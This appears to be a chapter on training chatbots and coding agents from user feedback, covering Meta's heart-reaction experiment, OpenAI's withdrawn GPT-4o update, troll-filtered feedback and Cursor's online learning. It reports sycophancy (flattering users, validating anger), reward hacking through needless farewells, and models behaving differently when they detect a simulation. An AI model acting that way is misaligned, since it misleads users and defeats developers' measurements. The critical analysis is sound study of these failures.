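### Quality ahead of clicks

A new service has few clicks to learn from, and clicks can reward the wrong thing. In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) worked on an Alibaba shopping assistant that suggests follow-up questions for shoppers to tap. An earlier click-based method used more than 20 million records, far more than a new assistant has. Their examples of bad suggestions include "Is there an iPhone 15 for 1 PHP?" (one Philippine peso), which many shoppers would tap only to be disappointed.

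Sun and colleagues did use clicks to get started, by training a small model to imitate sets of suggestions that had attracted at least one. They then switched to reinforcement learning with a different reward. A larger language model graded each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factually plausible, and whether it added something to the shopper's request. The reward was the product of the three grades:

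r = r(answerable) × r(factual) × r(informative).

Because the grades are multiplied, a suggestion with a zero for plausibility gets a total grade of zero, however tempting it is. Sun and colleagues looked for where the model needed more training by having it write several suggestions for the same unclicked conversation and measuring how much their grades varied. They added the conversations with the most variation to the next round of training.

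On a test set of 500 requests, the untrained model produced a full set of acceptable suggestions 37% of the time. This rate rose to 51% after training to imitate the clicked suggestions, 77% after training on the quality reward, and 86% after adding the difficult conversations. In an A/B test with real shoppers, the final model increased chat activity by 6.8%, orders by 8.5% and sales value by 12.8% compared with an earlier model.

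The orders are better evidence than the chat activity, because chat activity also rises when shoppers have to repeat themselves. The study is good evidence that a developer can improve a service before it has many clicks. It is weaker evidence that quality grades are a better training signal than clicks, because the earlier model had also learned by reinforcement learning and Sun and colleagues do not describe it as trained on clicks. They give no margins of error for the sales figures.

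### From reactions to training examples

Over the past decade, researchers have turned feedback into training data in several ways, most of which began by discarding some of the feedback. *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a telephone system that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. Its policy, a tiny neural network, chose whether to ask a question, confirm a detail, offer a restaurant or say goodbye. The researchers first trained it to imitate an existing system, then improved it by reinforcement learning. In their simulations, a conversation earned 20 points if it succeeded and lost one point per turn whether or not it succeeded.

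To train the system with people, the researchers paid callers and used 200 conversations. They kept a conversation only if the caller's rating of its success matched an objective check by the system. Such a filter would keep a five-star rating for undercooked chicken out of a cooking assistant's training data, provided the check covered temperature. But it also removes every case in which a user was fooled and every case in which the system technically succeeded but left the user unhappy, and developers need to study both. The check also requires the system to know what the caller wanted, which is much easier to arrange with paid testers than with the public.

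Callers rated 104 of 110 conversations (94.5%) as successful before training and 108 of 110 (98.2%) after. That difference could be due to chance, and the average quality rating rose only slightly, from 3.97 to 4.04 out of 5. Su and colleagues showed that a small policy could learn from very few conversations without getting worse, but their test was too small to establish that it improved.

Three years later, *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) introduced a "self-feeding chatbot" that produced its own training examples while making small talk with crowdworkers. The chatbot estimated from each message whether the person was satisfied. If so, it saved the message as an example of what to say in that situation. Otherwise, it asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and learned to predict the answer.

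Hancock and colleagues tested the bot by having it pick the right reply from 20 candidates. A bot trained on 20,000 messages from conversations between people was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 imitated messages raised this to 35.4%, adding 60,000 answers to the bot's question raised it to 37.8%, and adding both raised it to 39.7%. Adding both helped less when the bot had already trained on 131,000 messages between people, raising accuracy from 44.7% to 46.3%. On average, 20,000 answers to the question helped about as much as 60,000 imitated messages, presumably because each answer addressed a mistake the bot had just made.

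The bot did not learn from its own replies. When Hancock and colleagues added replies that had apparently satisfied people to the training data, the smaller bot's accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. Without the filter for satisfaction, it fell to 19.3%. Even with the filter, training the bot on its own replies reinforced its mistakes.

After training on only 1,000 examples, Hancock and colleagues' satisfaction classifier found 84% of the dissatisfied messages, and 84% of the messages it flagged were in fact dissatisfied. GPT-4o-mini did far worse on real conversations, but the classifier's task was probably easier. The bot's mistakes were often glaring, and Hancock and colleagues had removed borderline ratings from the data to separate satisfied from dissatisfied messages more clearly. False alarms also disrupted the user's conversation, because the bot apologised, asked its question and then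 started a new topic.

Imitating users works for small talk because both sides do the same thing, but a cooking assistant that imitated its users would learn to ask for recipes. It could still ask users what it should have said, but someone who asks when chicken is safe to eat can't supply the answer.

Campos, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning*, needed only a verdict of right or wrong. Their system answered a question by selecting a passage from a text. It usually chose an answer that it considered probable, with a small random element so that it also tried others. Each answer then received a weight in training:

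- e^β / q(answer) if the user marked it right
- e^(−β) / q(answer) if the user marked it wrong

Here q is the probability with which the system chose the answer, and β controls how much the feedback counts. Dividing by q compensates for probable answers coming up more often, so the system learns most from an approved answer that it had given a low probability. Campos and colleagues set β to 76, which gives a rejected answer almost no weight compared with an approved one.

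One experiment trained a system on questions about Wikipedia articles, then let it learn from verdicts on its answers to questions about cooking. Its score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 39.8 to 49.7, while training on the correct answers gave 50.6. This is impressive for so little information per answer, but the verdicts were simulated and never wrong. With β at 76, a single careless thumbs-up could teach the system a false answer almost as firmly as a true one. The method also used 50 sampled answers per question in each pass through the data, and no real service could ask its users to judge that many.

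### Which kind of feedback works best

For *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) collected several kinds of feedback on the same conversations. Crowdworkers asked BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, two chatbots that searched the internet before replying, for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes. They marked each reply good or bad, described any fault in words, and said which component had failed: the search query, the use of the search results, or something else, such as the reply itself. They then supplied a better query, a relevant passage or a better reply.

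The table shows how often bots trained on different types of feedback gave replies that crowdworkers marked as good. The results for good-or-bad verdicts are from Director, a method that scores each possible next word by how likely it is to lead to a bad reply.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Description of the fault | 37.0% | 51.3% |
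| Better reply | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Feedback on components | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Good-or-bad verdicts | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Verdicts and feedback on components | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Feedback on components was the most useful single kind for both bots. Developers can't tell from a complaint about the final reply whether the bot searched for the wrong thing or misread the right page. The order of the other kinds is less certain, because better replies beat simple verdicts for BlenderBot 2 but did worse than them for SeeKeR. The training method also mattered. BlenderBot 2 reached 36.1% instead of 37.8% when the researchers used the verdicts only to choose among finished replies.

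Different measures of success could also conflict. One method trained BlenderBot 2 on the candidate replies that a reward model scored highest. The share of good replies rose from 33.2% to 36.4%, but the average rating at the end of a conversation fell from 3.09 to 2.83. The fall could be due to chance, but it is a reason to evaluate whole conversations as well as single replies.

Xu, Ung and colleagues warn that asking for so much detail might drive users away, and suspect that lighter feedback or ordinary comments would work better in a public service. A task agent could ask about individual components only occasionally. For example, after a one-star rating, the cooking assistant might ask whether it had found the wrong recipe or explained the right one badly.

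### Malicious and careless feedback

Some users enjoy making a chatbot misbehave, and others press feedback buttons without much thought. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a plan to retrain the bot in successive large batches rather than during conversations. This gives developers time to filter the data before training, but users wait longer for improvements.

Xu, Ju and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. About 60,000 of 227,000 conversations met it. Crowdworkers judged 23% of the human messages in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 5% in the others.

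Discarding the whole adversarial group, the simplest filter, would remove most of the evidence about the bot's worst behaviour. The crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the bot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in the rest. At those rates, the adversarial group contained about 19,000 of the bot's roughly 31,000 inappropriate messages. The filter would also leave the bot with little training in handling hostile conversations.

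More selective filters try to keep the useful part. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested several on a safety classifier that learned from users' labels of messages as safe or unsafe. Each filter trains a model on part of the data and uses it to check the labels in the rest. One drops every message on which the model and the user disagree. Another drops everything from users who disagree with the model too often. A third drops those users and also drops the suspicious messages of the users who remain. The fourth gives each message a blended score,

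α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels,

and drops messages with low scores. Trust is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, and α sets how much the single message counts against the user's record.

The table shows the classifier's error rate under three conditions. In the second, half of the data came from trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. In the third, half came from trolls who submitted only unsafe messages with no obvious warning signs and labelled them safe.

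| Filter | Honest users only | Trolls who flip labels | Trolls who disguise unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Blended score | 4% | 15% | 30% |

Dropping suspicious messages also removes correct labels that differ from the model's predictions, and these labels are often the most useful for training it. Dropping suspicious users discards their good feedback too, and it works only if the service can recognise the same person over several messages. When everyone was honest, dropping users raised the error from 4% to 6%.

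Dropping both worked best against trolls who flipped labels. It caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of what it removed were troll examples, so it discarded nearly as much usable data as bad data. The blended score did no measurable harm among honest users, but about half of what it removed was also usable, and developers have to tune both α and the cut-off.

All four filters did worse than no filter against disguised unsafe messages. The filter that dropped suspicious users removed only troll examples in this condition and caught 63% of them, yet it had the highest error. The classifier trained on only about 200 messages, so losing data may have hurt it, and a larger service might fare better. But a developer can't assume that a filter that catches trolls also improves the classifier.

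Meta used paid labels as well as user feedback to train the next version of its bot, BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers made roughly 69,000 judgements, three for each of about 23,000 messages from people and the bot. Xu, Ju and colleagues combined these with users' reactions to train a reward model, then used its scores to train the bot. Evaluators marked 94.4% of the new bot's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers' judgements contributed to this large improvement, so it doesn't show how much Meta could have gained from users' reactions alone. Meta would also have to pay for more judgements whenever the bot or its audience changed enough to make the old ones unreliable.

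All of these filters also risk treating an unusual user as dishonest. The man with the dry chicken gives one star to the thermometer reminder, which most cooks accept, so a filter based on disagreement could easily classify him as a troll. Dropping his ratings would help keep the reminder in place for everyone else, but it would also discard his sincere complaint that the meat is dry, which the assistant could do something about.

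## Training a chatbot on users' approval

After cleaning the feedback, developers still have to decide how much an agent's training should depend on it. Meta tested three versions of Meta AI, its general-purpose chatbot, that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' Love reactions. OpenAI learned the importance of this decision from a failed update in April 2025, when it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training and withdrew the new version within days.

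### Why Meta chose hearts

Annotators' guidelines reflect researchers' idea of what users want. Han and colleagues argue that this idea becomes less reliable as a chatbot reaches more people, because the public's goals and values vary more than the guidelines allow for. They propose learning from users directly, though they call hearts a practical proxy for satisfaction.

Another Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), gives this argument some support. It involved AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team asked three annotators which of two replies was more engaging and trained reward models on the answers. These models agreed with a randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, barely more often than before this training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the models matched them 71% to 73% of the time. Trained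 annotators evidently often disagree about what is engaging, and guidelines can't resolve differences in taste. The team still made annotators' preferences the main reward, because they could control the quality of those judgements and found users' signals noisy even after extensive filtering.

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and linked to lasting satisfaction. To check the link, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much each had used the chatbot at the start. Users whose share of loved replies was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 40% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds means about 42% would stay.

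People who already like the chatbot will tend both to give hearts and to come back, so hearts may not cause users to stay, though Han and colleagues write as if they do. Ten percentage points is also an enormous change when only 0.1% of replies receive a heart. The most successful version in Meta's experiment raised that share by 0.028 percentage points. Even if the whole association were causal, this would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%, far too little for an A/B test to detect. The association was a fair reason to try training for hearts, but it doesn't show that doing so keeps users.

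### Predicting a heart

Han and colleagues tested their reward model on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in its training data. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time.

The model also ranked whole versions of the chatbot well. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions answer the same 10,000 requests, then compared each version's average predicted score with the change in Love reactions it had produced in a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. They suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to block any release that would make users less happy. But Meta had not trained any of these versions to earn Love reactions, and a predictor that works on ordinary replies can fail once a chatbot is trained to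 produce replies that score well.

Hearts may also be harder to learn from than annotators' verdicts. An annotator compares two replies to the same request, whereas a user gives a heart to a single reply, perhaps as thanks for something earlier in the conversation. Han and colleagues tested how much the lack of a comparison matters by discarding one reply from each pair in a public collection of paired verdicts. A model trained on the remaining single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two. This is reassuring, but the experiment did not test the effect of misplaced thanks, because the verdicts still came from people who had judged the reply in question.

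The heart predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Nie and colleagues had similar trouble with predictors of thumbs-up reactions. Their users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the full answer that followed, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Training a cooking assistant this way would do little to reward it for asking whether the chicken is whole or in pieces before giving a cooking time. The predictor's scores also depended on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and on the type of conversation, since users rate romantic role-play and requests for pictures with different frequency.

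### More hearts, less help

To train each version, Han and colleagues had the model write four replies to a request and used a reward model to pick the best one. Training then made replies like it more likely and penalized the model for moving too far from the original. They used separate sets of requests for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own reward model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

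| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions from live users | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals in testing | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Adding the same number to every score would change the percentages without changing which replies the model prefers. A more meaningful comparison uses the formula behind this type of reward model, in which annotators prefer the reply that scores *d* points higher with probability

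1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If the published scores are still on their original scale, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. The moderate version's drop in quality would be hard to notice in use. The aggressive version's drop is modest on average but may be larger on some requests.

Safety violations rose by more than one percentage point in both versions. This could be chance, since Han and colleagues don't give the number of test prompts. They say in their introduction that training raised Love reactions by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but this overstates how well the version with the 28% increase maintained them.

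The aggressive version also hacked its reward. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and it learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and kept saying goodbye as the gibberish continued.

Han and colleagues' own evidence suggests that there was some reward hacking in the moderate version, although they saw none. The share of its replies containing "bye" nearly tripled, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greets the moderate version and it replies that it was nice chatting. A cooking assistant with this habit might give the cook a recipe and say goodbye before finding out that he has no thermometer.

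Love reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks but were about as long as before. Some of the added reactions probably reflect a real improvement, since someone who wants company may well find a warmer reply better. Warmth helps much less when someone needs factual information, such as when chicken is safe to eat.

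### A thousand hearts per version

Each version in the A/B test answered at least a million prompts. At a base rate of 0.1%, a million prompts would yield about 1,000 Love reactions, compared with about 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. Han and colleagues' 95% intervals for the increase, as a share of the base rate, run from 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one.

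Detecting smaller improvements would take a much bigger test. The sample-size formula for star ratings, adapted to rates, gives about 6.4 million prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% lift. With one million prompts per version, the test could reliably detect only lifts of about 13% or more. The moderate version's lift was 9.7%, so Meta was somewhat lucky to detect it, and estimates that reach significance by luck tend to be too high.

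The intervals may also be too narrow. Meta randomly assigned users to versions, but Han and colleagues calculated the intervals as if every prompt were independent. One person may give hearts freely while another doesn't know that holding a finger on a message brings up the option. A hundred prompts from one such person contain less information than one prompt each from a hundred people. The standard correction multiplies the variance by

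1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of prompts per user and ρ measures how similar one user's reactions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose, for illustration, that each user sent 20 prompts and ρ was 0.05. The intervals would be 40% wider, and the moderate version's would run from −3% to 22%, so its gain could be due to chance. With 20 prompts per user, this would happen at any ρ above about 0.009. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant until ρ exceeded 0.4, so hearts almost certainly did become more common when Meta trained hard for them.

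The usual remedy is to calculate one figure per user and compare the averages of those figures. Nie and colleagues did this in their week-long tests.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

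According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

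Changes to a chatbot's training that are harmless separately can be harmful together. In an invented example, a cook asks whether he can tell by eye that chicken is cooked. The main reward scores an honest reply 10 points above a flattering one. An update adds a reward based on user ratings that favours the flattering reply by 6 points, and another change that favours it by 6 more. With either change alone, the honest reply still scores 4 points higher overall. With both, it scores 2 points lower, so training makes flattery more likely.

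OpenAI knows directly what went into the update, how its tests turned out and when it acted. Its explanation of the cause, which it calls its "early assessment", is much less certain. To separate the effects of the changes, it would have to retrain the model leaving out one change at a time, and it describes no such experiment. The evidence that memory contributed is especially weak, because OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

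In its first post about the incident, OpenAI explained more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, but in the second post it called the reward based on them an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, but outsiders can't tell how much of a change the new reward was.

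In Meta's experiment, only the weight on users' reactions varied, and the model's tone changed with it, which makes the ratings a more plausible cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Nie and colleagues noticed that their users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and they connect this with the same problem. Neither project shows what happened inside GPT-4o. The ratings probably contributed to its sycophancy, but how much is unknown.

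#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's tests on prepared conversations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B tests tracked users' ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and how they used ChatGPT. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so good ratings in these tests mostly confirmed that the training had worked and couldn't show whether users were rewarding the wrong thing.

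None of the tests required before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but OpenAI says none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

The Decoder, a technology news site, gives a harsher account based on a New York Times investigation. It reports that the version, known internally as HH, won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that management released it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. This report is second-hand and conflicts with OpenAI's statement about how clear the warning was. In both accounts, OpenAI let favourable data from users override the doubts of people who had tried the model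 by hand.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to testing by hand, add tests for sycophancy, let some users opt in to test updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first promise matters most because the decision to release was the one that went wrong. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since they seldom hear about releases that a company blocks.

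### Measuring sycophancy in live use

OpenAI later trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took conversations resembling real traffic, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. It had changed the system prompt as an emergency measure in April, but found that this had a more limited effect than changing the training.

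OpenAI tested its models for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages chosen because they could provoke a bad response. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, and GPT-5's slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, OpenAI also checked a random sample of the fast model's responses and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

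This is much better evidence than the A/B test of the GPT-4o update, because it measures sycophancy itself instead of whether users liked the answers. But OpenAI calls the live figures preliminary and gives no underlying rates, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it recognised sycophantic responses in live traffic, or whether it used the same method to supply the reward in training. If it did, part of the improvement could be reward hacking. The model might have learned to avoid the open praise that a grader notices while still approving of bad plans. Independent raters could check this by judging a random sample of responses without knowing which model wrote them.

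In a later addendum on sensitive conversations, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who may be experiencing psychosis or mania. It built these tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The tests can measure whether a new version handles hard cases better, but not how often such cases arise or how often users receive a bad answer.

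OpenAI still trains part of ChatGPT continuously on what users do. GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers each request, learns from when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. This is safer than training the models themselves on approval, because a router trained this way may send a hard question to the wrong model, but it can't make any model's answers more flattering.

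### Giving approval less weight

The simplest remedy is to reduce the weight of the reward for approval. In Meta's experiment, the moderate version lost 0.07 points of helpfulness and raised Love reactions by 9.7%, while the aggressive version lost 0.25 points and raised them by 28%. Helpfulness therefore fell by about 0.007 points for each 1% rise in Love reactions in the moderate version and 0.009 in the aggressive one. This difference is too small to rely on, given the uncertainty about the 9.7%. Lowering the weight seems to have reduced the gain in Love reactions and the loss of helpfulness in roughly the same proportion.

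When developers add rewards together, a flattering reply beats an honest one whenever

w × (flattering reply's lead in approval) > honest reply's lead on the other rewards,

where *w* is the weight on approval. Reducing *w* makes this rarer. It never rules it out, because users may like the flattering reply enough to make up for any weight above zero. The outcome also depends on the strength of the other rewards, so a weight that was safe in one update may be too high in the next, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o.

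Developers can also limit how far they push any one reward. Nie and colleagues began doing this after the twelfth version of their chatbot. Their reward model preferred that version's replies to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. In a live test, users were active on about as many days as before, but those who were active engaged 2.9% less. The chatbot also used more emojis. Nie and colleagues have since tried to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and the next three versions raised engagement again. Three successes can't establish that 65% is the right limit, but a large gap between two measures of improvement is a sensible warning sign.

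### Making helpfulness a condition

Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding a reply for predicted hearts only if it also scores highly for helpfulness. In their experiment, the helpfulness model scored replies to a separate set of requests, so it could not penalize needless farewells in the conversations used to train for hearts. Under their proposed condition, a farewell would earn a reward after "thanks, good night" but not after gibberish. The developers of the Alibaba shopping assistant did something similar by multiplying the assistant's grades together.

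Developers would have to require a minimum level of helpfulness in each reply. If they only require it on average, the model can give a careless answer about chicken and make up for it with excellent answers about cakes.

A condition on helpfulness also guards only against problems that the helpfulness model can detect. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts generally rose with helpfulness but fell as safety rose. Annotators might rate a chicken recipe as helpful even if it omitted the reminder to use a thermometer, and that recipe would pass. The cooking assistant would need a separate condition for safety, and for something as definite as 165°F, a check against the official chart would be more reliable than another model's score.

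Nie and colleagues predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but they did not use these predictions in reinforcement learning. They used them only as additional scores when selecting good replies for the model to imitate. The main reward came from annotators, which makes the method harder to game through flattery at the end of a conversation.

Using annotators doesn't make the chatbot more useful, though, because Nie and colleagues asked them which reply was more engaging. Their seventh version scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for Meta's Llama model of the same size. On one of two programming tests, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. Other differences in training may explain part of the gap, and someone talking to a fictional character may not mind it. But developers who replace users with annotators and ask them the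 same question will probably get a similar kind of chatbot.

### Waiting for longer-term signals

OpenAI's first post promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months later, says the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but gives no details of either. OpenAI says it cares more about whether users did what they came to do than about how long they spent, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, and treats this as a sign of usefulness.

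People return to products because they are useful, but also out of habit or loneliness. If The Decoder's account is right, return visits made the sycophantic version of GPT-4o look good. Measuring return visits for longer would not have helped OpenAI.

Chai, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, experimented with signals of users' approval before 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and a reward model chose which one to send. The researchers trained one reward model to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, another to predict whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third to predict both. Each version then served its own group of new users for 30 days,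 as did a version with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that predicted continuation produced the longest conversations but kept the fewest users, so a company that looked only at conversation length would have chosen the wrong model for its business. Star ratings were even less useful. About 84% of ratings on Chai were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

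Irvine and colleagues treat retention as what companies ultimately want, and their experiment shows that developers can raise it considerably. They did not measure whether users were better off. On an entertainment app, coming back is at least a rough sign of enjoyment. For a task agent it can be misleading, since a cook who has learned to roast a chicken properly may not need to ask again, and one whose chicken keeps coming out dry may return every week.

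A cooking assistant could instead ask the next day whether the meal turned out well and whether anyone felt ill. Unlike a rating given during cooking, the answer would reflect the result of the advice. But few people would answer, and some who fell ill would blame the wrong dish. The developers would also have to work out which of the assistant's replies affected the outcome, and Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals are much harder to predict from individual replies. Such answers would probably arrive too rarely to train the assistant directly, but they could show whether the highest-rated replies also lead to the best meals.

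## Releasing frequent updates without breaking what worked

Programmers usually react to suggested code within an hour by keeping it, changing it or complaining. Cursor uses these quick reactions to release new versions of its models several times a day. It did this first with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and then with Composer, which carries out whole requests.

### Tab's simple reward

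Tab shows a suggestion in the programmer's file, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Shomil Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

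0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor can make Tab offer suggestions more or less often by changing the reward values. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size. Without an adjustment like this, a model could get a high acceptance rate by suggesting little besides closing brackets.

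The trained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. This helps programmers because unwanted suggestions break their concentration, but Tab may have learned only when not to make a suggestion.

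RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the method using a language model's scores instead of feedback from Cursor's users. A small model's average test score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly above the score of a model about twenty times its size. But the same language model apparently provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so the experiment can't show whether programmers would accept more of the suggestions.

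### Why old data mislead

Tab's training method estimates how to change the weights from

average of (reward × the change that makes this action more likely).

The average has to cover the actions the current model would take, in the proportions it would take them. After an update, logs from the earlier model no longer meet this condition.

Suppose the cooking assistant gives a long thermometer reminder with 90% of its chicken recipes, and experienced cooks rate those replies poorly. An update cuts this to 30%, and most of the remaining reminders go to beginners who appreciate them. If the developers train on the old logs again, they will make the reminder even rarer because of complaints about replies that the assistant no longer gives. They can give more weight to old replies that the new version would still give, but this becomes unreliable as the versions diverge. The old logs also contain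 no reactions to replies that only the new version gives.

Cursor releases each version of Tab and collects fresh user reactions to it. In September 2025, each round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's cycle takes longer. It begins with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from programmers' sessions with the current version. Cursor releases the retrained model only if tests show no serious regressions, meaning failures at things that used to work. Jackson and colleagues note that the rewards are noisy and that training needs large batches of data to make progress.

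A five-hour batch also comes mostly from users in time zones where it is working hours. Programmers in India and California may use different tools or complain differently, so a model trained on successive batches could drift back and forth between suiting one group and suiting the other. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss this. Larger batches would reduce the problem but make updates less frequent.

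Live training is only useful for refining a model that is already good. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure, give three reasons. In a simulated programming environment, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and train on how the attempts compare, but a real user's request produces only one attempt. A bad attempt in live use also wastes a programmer's time, not just computing time. Finally, expensive processors stand idle while Cursor waits for users' reactions to the latest version.

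Cursor accepts these drawbacks because people are hard to simulate. Cassano adds that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation and use tricks there that it doesn't use with customers.

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5. These are the company's own figures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
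| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but Cursor gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If 10% of conversations had led to a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would reduce that to about 9.7%. A test would need about 144,000 conversations per version to detect such a change reliably. Cursor may well have that many conversations, but a small company copying its method would not.

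The test may also have measured the same behaviour that training rewarded. Cassano would not describe Composer's reward when the podcast's host asked about it. If the reward includes kept edits or users' satisfaction, the A/B test mainly shows that the training worked, as did OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

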